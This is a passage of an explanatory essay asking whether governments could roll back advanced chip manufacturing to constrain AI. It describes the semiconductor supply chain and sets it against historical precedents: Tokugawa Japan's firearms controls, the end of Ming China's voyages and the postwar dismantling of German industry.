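# Could societies deliberately roll back semiconductor manufacturing to constrain advanced AI?

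## Leading-edge chipmaking and what it would mean to reverse it

Semiconductor manufacturers print electronic circuits on discs of silicon and cut the discs into chips. Nearly all electronics depend on these chips, but advanced artificial intelligence depends on the few, very expensive factories, or fabs, that can make the newest ones in volume. Rolling back that manufacturing would mean deliberately removing an existing capability. This differs from declining to develop a technology because the plants are already running, and their owners and customers have strong reasons to keep them running.

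*What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, published on the website If Anyone Builds It, attributes recent AI progress to better chips, to more chips running for longer in each training run (the process in which a model learns from data), and to better algorithms. Algorithms can be copied for almost nothing, whereas chips have to be manufactured. One Nvidia H100, among the most common AI chips of mid-2025, cost around $30,000 and came from a supply chain in which some steps have a single supplier. Some researchers and campaigners therefore want governments to halt, cap or dismantle the production of such chips.

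### How an AI chip is made

An AI chip is a processor designed for the arithmetic used to train and run AI models, which is mostly multiplying large grids of numbers. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design most of these chips, but none of the four owns a fab, the factory where chips are made. Their engineers use specialised software to produce a set of patterns, one for each layer of the chip, which often takes years. Each pattern goes onto a mask, a plate that works roughly like a photographic negative.

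The fab starts with a bare wafer, a polished silicon disc 30 centimetres across. One machine deposits a thin film on the wafer, and another covers the film with a light-sensitive coating. In lithography, a machine uses light to project the mask's pattern onto the coating, repeating the exposure until copies of the pattern cover the wafer. Chemicals wash away part of the coating, and etching removes the film wherever the coating has gone, leaving one layer of circuitry. The wafer goes through this cycle dozens of times, with other steps in between that alter the silicon's conductivity or polish the surface flat. A mistake in a late layer wastes all the work underneath it, which is why chipmakers care so much about yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work.

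Lithography determines how fine the pattern can be. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, while extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine must work in a vacuum and steer the light with mirrors. According to If Anyone Builds It, an EUV machine weighs 200 tons, is about as big as a school bus, and sells for hundreds of millions of dollars. A fab can also make fine patterns with DUV by exposing the same layer several times, but this takes longer and lowers yield.

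After testing, the fab's customer has a logic die, the part that computes, but it is of little use for AI without fast memory. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips placed right beside the processor. Joining the two takes advanced packaging. Conventional packaging cannot fit in enough connections, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), a supply-chain account by a research group that tracks AI computing. In TSMC's version of advanced packaging, CoWoS, the logic die and the memory stacks sit side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. After a final round of tests, the chip goes into a server.

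Epoch AI estimates that the logic die is made roughly 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and packaged roughly 8 weeks before. So if every fab stopped processing new AI wafers tomorrow, new AI chips would probably keep arriving for about four months.

### Process nodes

Chipmakers sort their technology into generations called process nodes, labelled in nanometres, such as 28 nm, 7 nm and 3 nm. A smaller number means a newer generation with smaller, denser circuitry. The labels once matched a length on the chip, but they no longer do. Nordqvist (2026), in *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*, describes them as names for generations of manufacturing technology. One company's 3 nm process may therefore differ from another's, which would matter to anyone drafting a treaty based on these labels.

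The leading edge is the newest set of nodes in volume production, which in late 2026 means 3 nm and 2 nm. Most AI chips have used the generation before it. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips use variants of TSMC's 5 nm generation. Google's TPU v6 and Amazon's Trainium2 also use 5 nm. AMD's MI350 and Google's TPU v7 have moved to 3 nm, followed by Nvidia's Rubin generation. An order in 2025 to close only production lines at 3 nm and below would have severely disrupted phone and laptop manufacturing but left most of the AI chips then on sale unaffected.

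### Who holds each step

ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of EUV machines. ASML (2026) put its capacity for the standard type, called low-NA, at around 65 machines in 2026. It planned to add 30% for 2027 and was looking into another 30% for 2028, which would raise output to about 85 machines and then about 110. Its capacity for immersion DUV, the most capable DUV type, is around 130 machines a year, with the same growth planned. Nordqvist (2026), in *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*, reported that in October 2026 ASML expected its planned capacity to fall short of demand in both 2027 and 2028.

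ASML depends on a single supplier, the German firm Carl Zeiss SMT, for its lenses, mirrors and other critical optics. Tom's Hardware reports that the optical columns can be built only in two German towns, Oberkochen and Wetzlar, and, citing ASML's annual report, that Zeiss's capacity limits how many systems ASML can produce. Those two sites would be an unusually small target for a government that wanted to cap the growth of leading-edge chipmaking, though a cap there would not affect the machines that customers already own.

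How concentrated chip production looks depends on what is counted. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry (a firm that makes chips for other companies to sell), does about 90% of the world's advanced-node fabrication. Across foundries of all nodes, including older ones, Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* gives TSMC 75% of revenue, Samsung 6.4% and SMIC, China's largest foundry, 5%. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, uses a wider definition that includes companies making their own non-memory chips, and expects TSMC's share to be 44% in 2026. The 90% figure is the relevant one for AI, but it is a share of output and does not mean that only TSMC is able to make advanced chips.

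Intel and Samsung can also make leading-edge chips. Both brought 2 nm-class chips to market in the first quarter of 2026, Intel with its Panther Lake laptop processor and Samsung with the Exynos 2600 for phones, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). Intel is ahead of TSMC in one respect. It already prints some layers of Panther Lake in Oregon with High NA EUV, ASML's next generation of machine, which prints finer features, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026). TSMC doesn't plan to adopt High NA EUV until 2030. Samsung still has trouble with yield at 2 nm. Both companies are weaker competitors than TSMC, but they have working processes, and if TSMC alone shut down, its customers would immediately turn to them. SMIC is further behind because export controls keep it from buying EUV machines.

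Discussions of TSMC tend to leave out memory. Three firms make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for the world's leading AI chips. In the second quarter of 2026, the South Korean company SK Hynix had 50% of the market, Samsung 33% and the American company Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share*. A year earlier Samsung had 15%. A supplier that can more than double its share in a year could also take over much of the business of a rival that was shut down, so a rollback aimed at memory would have to apply to all three. Epoch AI estimates that memory made up 63% of spending on AI chip components by the end of 2025, compared with 13–14% for the logic dies.

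So few firms are left because fabs have become so expensive. *Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay on whether governments could regulate the growth of computing power, lists construction costs of about $1.5 billion for a fab in 1998, $3 billion in 2007 and $5 billion in 2010. In 2017 the head of the chipmaker GlobalFoundries put a 7 nm fab at $10–12 billion and a 5 nm one at $14–18 billion. For TSMC's planned "1 nm" node, due in 2028, the essay gives more than $32 billion. These figures come from different companies and cover projects of different sizes, so they are better evidence of the upward trend than of what a typical fab costs.

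TSMC is spending $60–64 billion on plant and equipment in 2026 and has nearly 20 factories under construction, according to *台积电法说会*, Zhang's report on the company's October 2026 earnings call. It plans to build thirteen plants in Taiwan over the next few years and five or six abroad. The new 3 nm capacity includes a fab in Arizona, due to start production in the third quarter of 2027, and one in Japan, due in 2028. At present, rolling back TSMC's most advanced lines would need Taiwan's consent above all. As these overseas fabs open, it would also need the consent of their host governments, which have usually paid part of the construction cost.

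### What else comes off the same lines

Fabs do not specialise in AI. TSMC's leading-edge lines also make processors for phones, laptops and servers, as well as networking chips. TSMC (2025) reports making 11,878 products for 522 customers in 2024 across all its nodes.

AI's share of leading-edge production is hard to measure. Epoch AI estimates that the four big American designers used only about 12% of the world's 3–5 nm logic wafers in 2025, out of a supply of some 3.2 to 3.5 million. That is about 400,000 wafers for AI and seven times as many for everything else. Yet high-performance computing brought in 68% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and smartphones 21%. These figures are not directly comparable. As Nordqvist points out, high-performance computing is a broader category than AI. It includes ordinary server and PC processors. Expensive wafers also make up more of revenue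 than they do of wafer counts. The figures are a year apart as well, and AI chips were moving to 3 nm during that year. AI's true share of wafers in late 2026 is probably well above 12% and still rising, but phones and computers remain a very large part of these fabs' output.

By contrast, the same four designers took more than 90% of the world's HBM memory and CoWoS packaging capacity in 2025 (a second Epoch AI estimate puts their share of CoWoS at 80–85% after TSMC expanded capacity). Hardly anyone else wants these components, so a government could stop production of most AI chips at the memory or packaging stage without restricting the logic wafers that the phone industry uses, at least until designers found a workaround.

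### Four depths of rollback

Proposals to "shut down" advanced chipmaking can mean very different things. Four depths cover most of them, from the mildest to the most destructive:

1. Freeze research on better chipmaking. Fabs carry on at today's nodes.
2. Stop making new AI chips, while the same fabs go on making other chips.
3. Close all production beyond a chosen node, whatever the chips are for.
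4. Destroy the equipment and disperse the teams that know how to run it.

None of the four touches the AI chips already in datacentres. Those would go on running until they failed or somebody took them away.

Depth 1 targets Moore's law, the long-running tendency of chipmakers to fit about twice as many transistors on a chip every two years. *Slowing Moore's Law* argues that if all research stopped, fabs could make existing lines somewhat more efficient, but improvement would then level off. That is plausible for the quality of each chip, but a research freeze would limit the number of chips much less. TSMC's new fabs in Arizona and Japan will run a 3 nm process that engineers finished developing years ago, and ASML could add its extra machines without inventing anything. The world's stock of AI computing power would therefore still grow for years, though with familiar kinds of chips. Designers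 could also keep improving chip layouts at a fixed node, unless the freeze covered design as well.

Depth 2 requires inspectors to tell an AI chip from a phone chip. *If Anyone Builds It* considers this easy at present, because AI chips carry large amounts of HBM and special circuits for multiplying grids of numbers, but concedes that designs would change over time. They surely would, because a ban defined by memory bandwidth gives every designer a reason to build something just under the limit, and inspectors would have to revise the definition every year or two. The same source treats a ban on all new AI chips as a fallback in case monitoring and smuggling controls fail, since it would also forfeit the chips' harmless uses. A deeper problem is that depth 2 leaves in place everything needed to resume production. The fabs keep running and their engineers stay in practice, so a country that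 chose breakout (leaving or cheating on the agreement to get ahead of the others) could be making AI chips again within months.

Depth 3 removes that option for whichever nodes it covers, and the choice of node makes an enormous difference. From the revenue split that Zhang records for the third quarter of 2026, it is simple to work out what each line would have cost TSMC:

| Close this node and everything newer | Share of TSMC's wafer revenue lost |
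|---|---|
| 2 nm | 8% |
| 3 nm | 41% |
| 5 nm | 69% |
| 7 nm | 79% |

Most AI chips sold up to 2025 came from the 5 nm generation, so a closure meant to stop chips as good as those has to start at the third row. TSMC is converting 5 nm equipment to make 3 nm wafers and shifting capacity between its 7, 5 and 3 nm lines. The machines are therefore not tied to one node, and a fab left open at 5 nm could partly restore 3 nm production. A rule about machines would be easier to check than a rule about nodes, because EUV scanners are enormous and one company makes and services them all, so an inspector could count them. But a ban on EUV would still permit whatever a determined firm can make with DUV and repeated exposures.

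Only depth 4 targets the ability to start again. *Slowing Moore's Law* imagines the fabs gone while research continues, and concludes that the knowledge would be "sterile", because people could then make chips only by hand, in small and costly batches. That seems right for the first few years, but in the decade after, the same people might have built new fabs, which is why depth 4 includes the teams as well as the equipment. Dispersing the teams would mean moving tens of thousands of engineers at TSMC, Samsung, Intel, ASML, Zeiss and their suppliers into other work and keeping them from regrouping. *If Anyone Builds It* guesses that even a technologically advanced country would need more than a decade to replicate the supply chain. That guess is about newcomers, and reconstitution, the rebuilding of a capability by people who have had it before, could be faster. How much faster is one of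 the main things we might learn from history.

### Three questions for the historical cases

Governments, occupying armies and treaty bodies have given up, banned or confiscated technologies that were already mastered. None of those technologies looks much like a chip fab, and knowing only that a past rollback worked or failed is a poor guide to how another would go. Three questions help identify the lessons that do carry over.

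The relevance of a precedent depends partly on who enforced it. A ruler with a monopoly of force at home has a different task from an alliance of equals who must monitor each other. The states that matter most for chipmaking include Taiwan, South Korea, the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and Germany, while China is outside the group and working hard to develop its own industry. No single authority governs all of them, so a precedent that depended on military occupation is less relevant than one in which sovereign states accepted inspectors.

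Reversing leading-edge chipmaking would take business from very profitable companies. TSMC earned a net profit of NT$763 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, on a gross margin of 66%, and ASML made almost €5 billion in the same three months. Firms that most people do not associate with AI would also lose money. Zeiss is best known to the public for spectacles and camera lenses, but ZEISS's *Report of the Supervisory Board* shows that its chip-equipment segment brought in more than €5 billion of the group's €11.9 billion revenue in the 2024/25 financial year. Companies that profitable can lobby against a ban for years, and the governments that tax and subsidise them will listen. It therefore matters whether the companies that lost money in earlier cases were compensated, had a substitute product to sell, or were simply too weak to object, and whether anyone else could take over their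 business.

Some chipmaking knowledge is recorded in patents, manuals and design files, which would outlast a closure of the fabs unless somebody destroyed every copy. Some is built into the machines. The rest is tacit knowledge, the skill that people and teams gain by practice and cannot fully write down, such as how to keep a 2 nm line at a good yield from week to week. Tacit knowledge fades on its own when people retire or change trades. Whether a closure lasted a few years or a few decades would depend largely on how quickly that knowledge faded and how much of it a later team could recover from the documents.

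## Firearms in Tokugawa Japan

Since the 1980s, Japanese historians have rejected the popular story that Japan gave up guns, according to Enomoto (2018) in *Giving Up the Gun?*. In that story, the Japanese learned to make excellent guns, fought some of the largest gun battles of the sixteenth century, and then went back to swords for more than two hundred years. Japan is the example most often cited to show that a society can give up a technology it has mastered, and the story, if true, would be an encouraging precedent for anyone hoping to reverse advanced chipmaking.

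### From civil war to peace

In 1543 a storm drove a ship carrying Portuguese traders to Tanegashima, an island off southern Japan. The island's lord bought two of their matchlocks, muskets in which a smouldering cord lights the powder, and ordered a swordsmith to copy them, according to *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, a text from Japan's transport and tourism ministry (MLIT). Simpler handguns had reached Japan earlier, but the matchlock spread quickly. *Tools and regalia* (Galindo García, 2026) reports that smiths in three places were producing it by 1545. Japan's regional lords, the daimyo, were fighting a long civil war, and they all wanted guns.

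The Date family of Sendai sent 100 gunners, 100 spearmen and 50 archers to the invasion of Korea in 1592. At the battle of Sekigahara in 1600, it fielded 1,200 gunners, 850 spearmen and 200 archers. The most famous gun battle is Nagashino, in 1575, although Hoya, a historian at the University of Tokyo, notes doubts about the rotating volleys said to have won it.

Morillo (1995), in *Guns and Government*, shows that Japan's armies were already growing and shifting towards infantry before guns arrived in 1543, because stronger regional governments could recruit and drill more men. The lords then bought guns and gave them to troops who were used to taking orders. Because guns spread through the lords, their use could also decline once the lords had nobody to fight.

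Tokugawa Ieyasu won the Battle of Sekigahara in 1600, became shogun (military ruler) in 1603 and defeated his last rivals at Osaka in 1615. In 1637–38 villagers in the south-west rose against their lords in the Shimabara rebellion, and both sides used guns. After that Japan had no serious war, at home or abroad, until the 1860s.

### Perrin's thesis

Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, made the story famous in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). While serving in the Korean War, he learned that a Japanese army with guns had reached the same Chinese border centuries earlier. According to the Nippon Foundation, that led him to wonder what had become of the samurai's guns.

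He argued that the Japanese deliberately gave up guns for over two centuries after 1637, and that the country became almost entirely gun-free. He put this down partly to the samurai, a large warrior class that resented a weapon with which a peasant could kill a trained swordsman, and partly to the prestige of the sword and the safety of living on islands. Kirkus Reviews (1979) called the episode "history's one instance of successfully turning back the clock", and the Nippon Foundation's account recommends it as a model for controlling nuclear weapons.

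In *a giant step back*, an early review, Watt (1979) enjoyed the story but could not see how the episode proved Perrin's claim that "a no-growth economy is perfectly compatible with a prosperous and civilized life". Historians of Japan raised the more basic objection that Perrin had the facts wrong.

### The guns that stayed

Gun production in Sakai, one of the two main gunmaking centres, peaked well after 1637, when, in Perrin's account, Japan turned away from guns. According to figures collected by Galindo García, Sakai could make about 290 guns a year in the 1620s. Its smiths made 3,883 in 1653 and could still make around 2,500 a year in the 1660s.

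The decline came later and was steep. By about 1700 Sakai was making either 500 guns a year or fewer than 50 (Galindo García gives both figures), and its number of gunsmiths fell from 67 in 1695 to about 20 in 1715. The figures for Kunitomo, the other main centre, are less useful. Galindo García presents 387 guns for 1625–1673 and 284 for 1706–1714 as a fall. These numbers make more sense as yearly orders, because if they are totals, the yearly average quadrupled.

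*The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009), by the historian David Howell, which the volunteer-written SamuraiWiki (2012) summarises, argues that for most of the period people thought of guns as farm tools. The authorities classed physically identical guns by purpose. Most were for hunting or for frightening animals off crops, and a very few were for self-defence. Hunters owned their guns outright, but farmers' guns nominally belonged to the authorities. Farmers were supposed to hand them back outside the growing season, or at least for a few days each year. Many families probably kept them and passed them on.

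Estimates for the whole country range from 150,000 to 200,000 guns. Howell notes that this range is based on the size of the samurai class, so the true number could be much higher. Local records are more reliable. Enomoto reports that villagers in major parts of the Kumamoto domain (a domain was a lord's territory) had 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. Perrin dates Japan's supposed renunciation of guns to a year within that period. In Matsumoto in 1687, villagers had more than 1,000 guns, while the samurai had only 200. The 955 households of one mountain district had 436 guns in 1745 and 586 in 1836.

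After the Shimabara rebellion, the lord of Karatsu confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels in his territory. The shogunate then replaced him, and in 1639 the new lord gave the guns back. The shogunate would probably not have allowed this if it had been trying to abolish firearms.

The shogunate and the lords did take many guns away, though, and this tends to get lost in the reaction against Perrin. Galindo García gives the results of gun surveys in several domains, three of which include confiscations:

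| Domain | Hunting | Scaring animals | Self-defence | Confiscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matsumoto | 87 | 439 | 14 | 500 |
| Owari | 1,478 | 1,302 | not given | 3,080 |
| Kishū | 3,983 | 3,011 | not given | 8,013 |

If the confiscated guns were counted separately from the licensed ones, as they were in Matsumoto, inspectors removed about half of the guns they found. Perrin was wrong that Japan became gun-free, but he was right that guns fell out of use in warfare and that gunmaking shrank. Those two changes still need explaining.

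### How the shogunate kept control

Ieyasu began by restricting gunmakers. In 1607 he made Nagahama, the district around Kunitomo, the only authorised centre for producing guns and gunpowder. Its smiths could not travel to other provinces or share their methods, and they had to report sales to Edo (now Tokyo), the shogun's capital. Orders fell, and some smiths left for Sakai or turned to making swords and tools. Ieyasu then appointed a magistrate to stop the rest from leaving, and paid them a stipend whether or not they made guns, so they had no need to sell in secret. Around 1625 the arrangement covered four master families and forty ordinary ones, few enough that it cost the government very little.

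The monopoly was never complete, since Sakai made thousands of guns. But Sakai's smiths also needed the shogunate's approval to sell, and many went into debt waiting for it to pay for guns it had ordered. Kunitomo's smiths could not take private commissions until 1731, and Sakai's could not until 1746. By then unofficial local gunsmiths had taken much of the village trade, which suggests that the rules did more to ruin the licensed producers than to end production.

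The lords were potentially far more dangerous than the villagers, and the shogunate handled them differently. From 1635 it required them to spend alternate years in Edo and leave their wives and heirs there, effectively as hostages. The travel and the households in the capital used up money that might have paid for armies. Guards at checkpoints on the main roads searched for guns entering the city. Yet the lords kept their domains and their soldiers. Morillo describes Tokugawa Japan as a managed federation of states, and points out that weapons stopped improving even though those states survived. The states had stopped competing militarily, so a lord lost nothing by doing without better guns.

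The shogunate introduced a licensing system for villagers' guns. It restricted guns around Edo in 1657, required licences for hunters in 1661, and created a commissioner of firearms in 1687 to find unregistered guns. Villages handled most of the daily administration. Enomoto describes a village that refused to renew a man's permission because his neighbours thought him selfish, and gave the gun to somebody they trusted. The penalties for misuse were severe. Under an ordinance of 1610, if villagers used guns, bows or spears in a dispute over land or water, the authorities would kill everyone in the village.

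Enomoto also describes an informal bargain in which lords did not fire on protesting villagers, and villagers who brought guns to a protest used them only to signal. This helps explain why Japan had so little gun violence despite having many working guns.

Even so, officials never knew how many guns there were, though the regime used hostages, road checkpoints and collective punishment, and the guns were at least as long as a man's arm. Officials had to repeat the licensing order in 1675, and lords often made only a show of enforcing such edicts. In the early nineteenth century, inspectors found unregistered guns in 498 villages around Edo and offered to register them without punishment. In one village that Howell studied, headmen preparing for an inspection counted 94 guns, and a recount found six more.

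The last condition was the lack of a foreign enemy. The shogunate expelled the Portuguese in 1639 and soon confined the Dutch to Dejima, an artificial island at Nagasaki. It could exclude traders, but it could not have stopped a determined invader with better weapons. The whole system depended on no such invader coming, and it was largely luck that none did for two centuries.

### What Japan lost and what it kept

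*Guns for the Samurai* (Romanchev, 2024) reports that the Japanese matchlock stayed in service almost unchanged from the 1540s to the 1860s. The Japanese knew from 1643 about the flintlock, which uses a spark instead of a burning cord, and a Dutch captain presented one to the shogun in 1721. The flintlock remained a curiosity because hunters and farmers did not need it and the samurai had no battles to use it in.

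Japan also fell behind in tactics. European armies trained ranks of men to fire together, whereas Japanese gunnery, according to Hoya, emphasised individual marksmanship. The samurai had turned shooting into a martial art. Galindo García counts 72 scrolls on the subject from eight schools between 1608 and 1621, and more than 200 by the end of the Tokugawa period. *Displaying Authority* (Lauro, 2012) describes how guns were used to display their owners' rank and power in processions, hunts, weddings and funerals. These practices preserved marksmanship but gave nobody experience of commanding thousands of gunners in the field.

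The craft of gunmaking survived. Kunitomo's workshops made matchlocks for four centuries, according to MLIT, and late in the Tokugawa period a group of swordsmiths opened a new gun works in Bizen, in western Japan. The surviving smiths had guns to repair and occasional orders to fill, so apprentices could keep learning the trade's tacit knowledge from working gunsmiths instead of having to rely on written records.

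### Rearmament after 1853

Takashima Shūhan, a Nagasaki official, obtained Western guns from Dutch traders, studied them, and learned to make them. He demonstrated Western gunnery near Edo in 1841. The shogunate bought his weapons, then jailed him the following year. In 1853 an American squadron under Commodore Matthew Perry arrived to demand that Japan open its ports. The shogunate pardoned Takashima, and according to MLIT, he was one of the shogunate's military instructors by 1856.

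Production restarted quickly. Hoya reports that officials planned in 1855 to make 10,000 guns at an armoury in Edo, and that gunnery teachers working under contract finished 8,000 in 1861. The guns were modelled on a Dutch musket of 1845, and most guns of this kind in Japan were made domestically. Japan, whose smiths had spent two centuries on matchlocks, could therefore produce a fairly recent European musket in quantity within eight years of Perry's arrival.

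By then the matchlock was outdated, because Western armies were adopting rifles, whose grooved barrels spin the bullet and make it fly straighter. Hoya cites a test in which smoothbore muskets hit a large target 400 yards away with 4.5% of their shots, while rifles firing the new Minié bullet hit it with 52.5%. At an 1865 contest in the Satsuma domain, an 11-year-old boy with an American rifle outshot a matchlock master and his chief disciples. Japanese workshops could copy some rifles, but not the newest ones, which loaded at the rear of the barrel. Japan had to import those, along with much of the ammunition.

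Romanchev's figures for each port add up to about 5,800 small arms imported into Japan in 1863, almost 83,000 in 1865 and nearly 168,000 in 1867. The total for 1863–69 is 607,009, about three times the higher estimate of the country's entire earlier stock. (A fire destroyed part of Yokohama's records for 1866, and a lower estimate of the total is 516,844.) *The Global Weapons Trade and the Meiji Restoration* (Hellyer and Fuess, 2020) finds that demand for arms overshadowed every other form of foreign trade.

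The shogunate lost control of guns at the same time. An 1858 treaty had given it control of the arms trade, but within a year it was allowing purchases in the open ports, and it did not try to reverse this until 1863. It could not afford to rearm the country alone, and some of the lords it allowed to rearm were its enemies. In 1866 the Chōshū domain's riflemen defeated the shogunate's army, and in 1868–69 Chōshū, Satsuma and their allies won the civil war that ended the old regime.

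Tokugawa Japan is good evidence that a ruler without rivals can keep a technology from advancing for a very long time, but poor evidence that a ruler can remove one, because the guns, gunsmiths and shooters remained. The recovery also depended on other countries, which had kept improving their guns and were willing to sell them.

In 1945–46, Japan did undergo something closer to the disarmament Perrin described. The American-led occupation ordered Japan's police to collect weapons from the population, and Enomoto reports that they had taken 395,891 rifles and 384,212 hunting guns by the end of March 1946. Enomoto traces Japan's strict modern gun laws to that programme rather than to a centuries-old tradition.

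### The end of Ming China's ocean voyages

Writers often pair Japan's guns with Ming China's ocean voyages as cases of renunciation. Between 1405 and 1433 the admiral Zheng He led seven state expeditions through Southeast Asia and the Indian Ocean, some reaching East Africa, with fleets that could carry more than 27,000 people. Then the court stopped sending them. The expeditions were expensive and served largely to display imperial power and bring foreign rulers into China's tribute system. The Yongle emperor, who had launched them, died in 1424, and his successors faced a Mongol threat on the northern frontier. The great ships rotted or went to other uses, and shipbuilders lost the work that had kept them in practice.

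Historians dispute how much China gave up. The official *Ming History*, finished three centuries after the voyages, gives the length of the largest ships as well over 120 metres. Many scholars doubt that a wooden ship of that size could have survived the open ocean, and favour a length closer to 60 or 70 metres. If they are right, the loss of skill was smaller than popular accounts suggest. Historians also disagree about whether an official hid or burned Zheng He's records in the 1470s to prevent another voyage. Chinese seafaring continued after the voyages ended. The dynasty had banned private overseas trade since 1371, but merchants smuggled on a huge scale, and the court legalised much of the trade in 1567. An emperor could end the voyages by refusing to pay for them, because no one else funded them, but two centuries of prohibition failed to stop private trade, which made money for the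 merchants.

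## The dismantling of German industry after 1945

After the First World War, the victors tried to disarm Germany while leaving most of the country unoccupied. The Treaty of Versailles (1919) limited the German army to 100,000 men, banned tanks, military aircraft, submarines and poison gas, and allowed only approved factories to make arms. Allied officers inspected barracks and factories and oversaw the destruction of many guns and aircraft. But they relied on German officials to show them what Germany had, and they left in 1927.

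Evasion had begun long before that. The steelmaker Krupp kept developing guns through the Swedish firm Bofors, and German naval engineers designed submarines at an office in the Netherlands. The Soviet Union, also excluded from the postwar settlement, let the German army train pilots at Lipetsk from 1925 and later test tanks near Kazan and gas weapons near the Volga. The stations were small, and they closed in 1933, but they kept designers and instructors in practice, which helped Germany rearm quickly once Hitler openly repudiated the limits in 1935. Versailles had also left most of German heavy industry standing, and during the next war many Allied planners concluded that disarmament would have to include the factories.

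### From the Morgenthau memorandum to Potsdam

Henry Morgenthau, the American Treasury secretary, proposed the most drastic version in a memorandum of September 1944. He wanted to strip the Ruhr, Germany's coal and steel region, of its industry and close its mines, leaving Germany largely agricultural. Roosevelt and Churchill initialled a short text along these lines that month, but Roosevelt backed away once the newspapers found out. Part of the idea survived in JCS 1067, the 1945 directive to American occupation commanders, which barred them from taking steps towards Germany's economic recovery. But the directive had deliberate loopholes, and the War Department, whose officers had to apply it, opposed the thinking behind it.

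At Potsdam, in July and August 1945, the American, British and Soviet leaders agreed to prohibit German production of arms, aircraft and seagoing ships, and to remove or destroy any other industrial capacity that a peacetime Germany didn't need. Germans were to live no better than the European average. Each occupying power would take factory equipment from its own zone as reparations. The Soviet Union would also get 10% of what the others dismantled in the west, and another 15% in exchange for food and other goods.

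A US State Department briefing paper for the conference favoured removing as much equipment as possible but already advised against committing to permanent restrictions. A later American policy statement (in GHDI, an online archive of German historical documents) added that removals must leave Germany able to export enough to pay for essential imports. This was hard to achieve because the industries that had armed Germany also earned most of its export income.

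### The plan of March 1946

The four occupying powers, now including France, spent six months and 64 committee meetings turning the Potsdam agreement into specific figures. The result was the Level of Industry plan of March 1946. *A year of Potsdam, the German economy since the surrender*, a report from later that year by the American military government (OMGUS), reproduces the plan in full.

Steel was the central item. The plan cut capacity to 7.5 million tons a year, 39% of what Germany had made in 1936, and capped output at 5.8 million tons. It set heavy engineering at 31% of its 1938 level and basic chemicals at 40% of their 1936 level. The planners expected industry as a whole to shrink to 50–55% of its 1938 size.

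Besides arms, aircraft and ships, the plan banned outright the production of other goods, including primary aluminium, magnesium, radioactive materials, radio transmitters, heavy tractors and large machine tools. Production of synthetic petrol, synthetic rubber, synthetic ammonia and ball bearings was also to end, but only once Germany could import and pay for them. Where practicable, the steelworks left in Germany were to be the older ones.

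The plan named no factories and left the list for later. According to Vonyó (2018), in *The Audit of Defeat*, the first plan earmarked about 1,800 factories in West Germany for dismantling.

The plan depended on four assumptions: Germany's borders would stay where they were, its population would be 66.5 million in 1949, other countries would buy its exports without discrimination, and the occupiers would run it as one economy. The planners projected balanced trade. Exports of metal goods and machinery would fall to 37% of their 1936 value, and Germany would make up part of the loss by exporting more coal, textiles, glass and ceramics. Food would account for half the cost of imports. OMGUS admitted that it would be "almost a miracle" if the plan had no faults, and warned that the plan could not work if each zone was run separately.

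By then the occupying powers were following separate policies in their zones. In May 1946, barely a month after the first equipment had left Bremerhaven for the Soviet Union, the American deputy military governor, Lucius Clay, halted reparations deliveries from the American zone to the Soviet and French zones.

### How the programme shrank

In August 1947 the British and Americans replaced the 1946 plan in their two zones, which they now ran jointly. The *Revised Plan for Level of Industry in the Anglo-American Zones* (GHDI, 1947) conceded that the assumptions of 1946 had failed and that the old steel limit could not have supported even the shrunken economy the old plan was meant to allow. The new limits allowed the two zones roughly the level of industry that Germany had in 1936.

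| | Germany before the war | 1946 plan, all Germany | 1947 plan, British and American zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel (tons a year) | 19.2 million | 7.5 million | 10.7 million |
| Passenger cars a year | 245,000 | 40,000 | 160,000 |
| Machine tools (Reichsmarks a year) | 645 million | 74 million | 170 million |
| Copper (tons a year) | 292,000 | 140,000 | 215,000 |

The last column covers only part of the country, so the real increase was larger than the table shows. The higher car quota spared the whole German car industry, including the Volkswagen works at Wolfsburg, which the first plan had treated as surplus. British troops had already helped reassemble the plant's production lines.

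The list of plants also shrank by several hundred, though sources differ on how many remained. *Inter-Allied Reparation Agency* (1949), a journal summary of the work of the agency that distributed the equipment, gives 858 plants on the western list of October 1947. Vonyó gives 859 plus another 176 in the French zone, but the figure of 858 probably already includes the French plants.

The Marshall Plan, the American programme of aid for European recovery, began in 1948 and made the rest of the list look absurd, since the American government was now paying to rebuild European industry while helping to take German factories apart. Paul Hoffman, who ran the programme, told the British that advisers and Congress had together asked him to save 373 plants. According to a State Department record of the talks, the British foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, considered an end to dismantling "completely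 out of the question". A committee of American industrialists then studied 381 plants and recommended keeping 167, according to *Sharp Reduction*, an April 1949 newspaper report in Papers Past. The three western governments agreed to keep 159 plants or parts of plants.

That was supposed to be final, and in September 1949 the State Department was still telling its officials in Germany that the United States had committed to removing every plant left on the list. Two months later the western powers signed the Petersberg Agreement with Konrad Adenauer, chancellor of the new West German state. GHDI's *The Petersberg Agreement* (1949) lists eleven synthetic oil and rubber plants and seven steelworks where dismantling was to stop at once, including the August Thyssen works, one of the largest in the Ruhr. All dismantling in West Berlin stopped as well.

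By 1950 the western powers had taken equipment from 706 plants and cut steel capacity by 6.7 million tons. West Germany still had about 14 million tons of capacity in 1951, so it may have lost roughly a third of its steel industry. Other sectors lost much less. Dismantling was also slow. According to Hansard (1949), the record of parliamentary debates, crews in the British zone were dismantling 204 plants in the spring of 1949 and finished 12 of them in three months. At that rate, the remaining 192 would have taken another four years.

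### Why the occupiers gave up

Germany had no army or national government, and Allied troops could enter any factory. The Allies still failed to enforce their plan to dismantle German industry because enforcing it hurt them.

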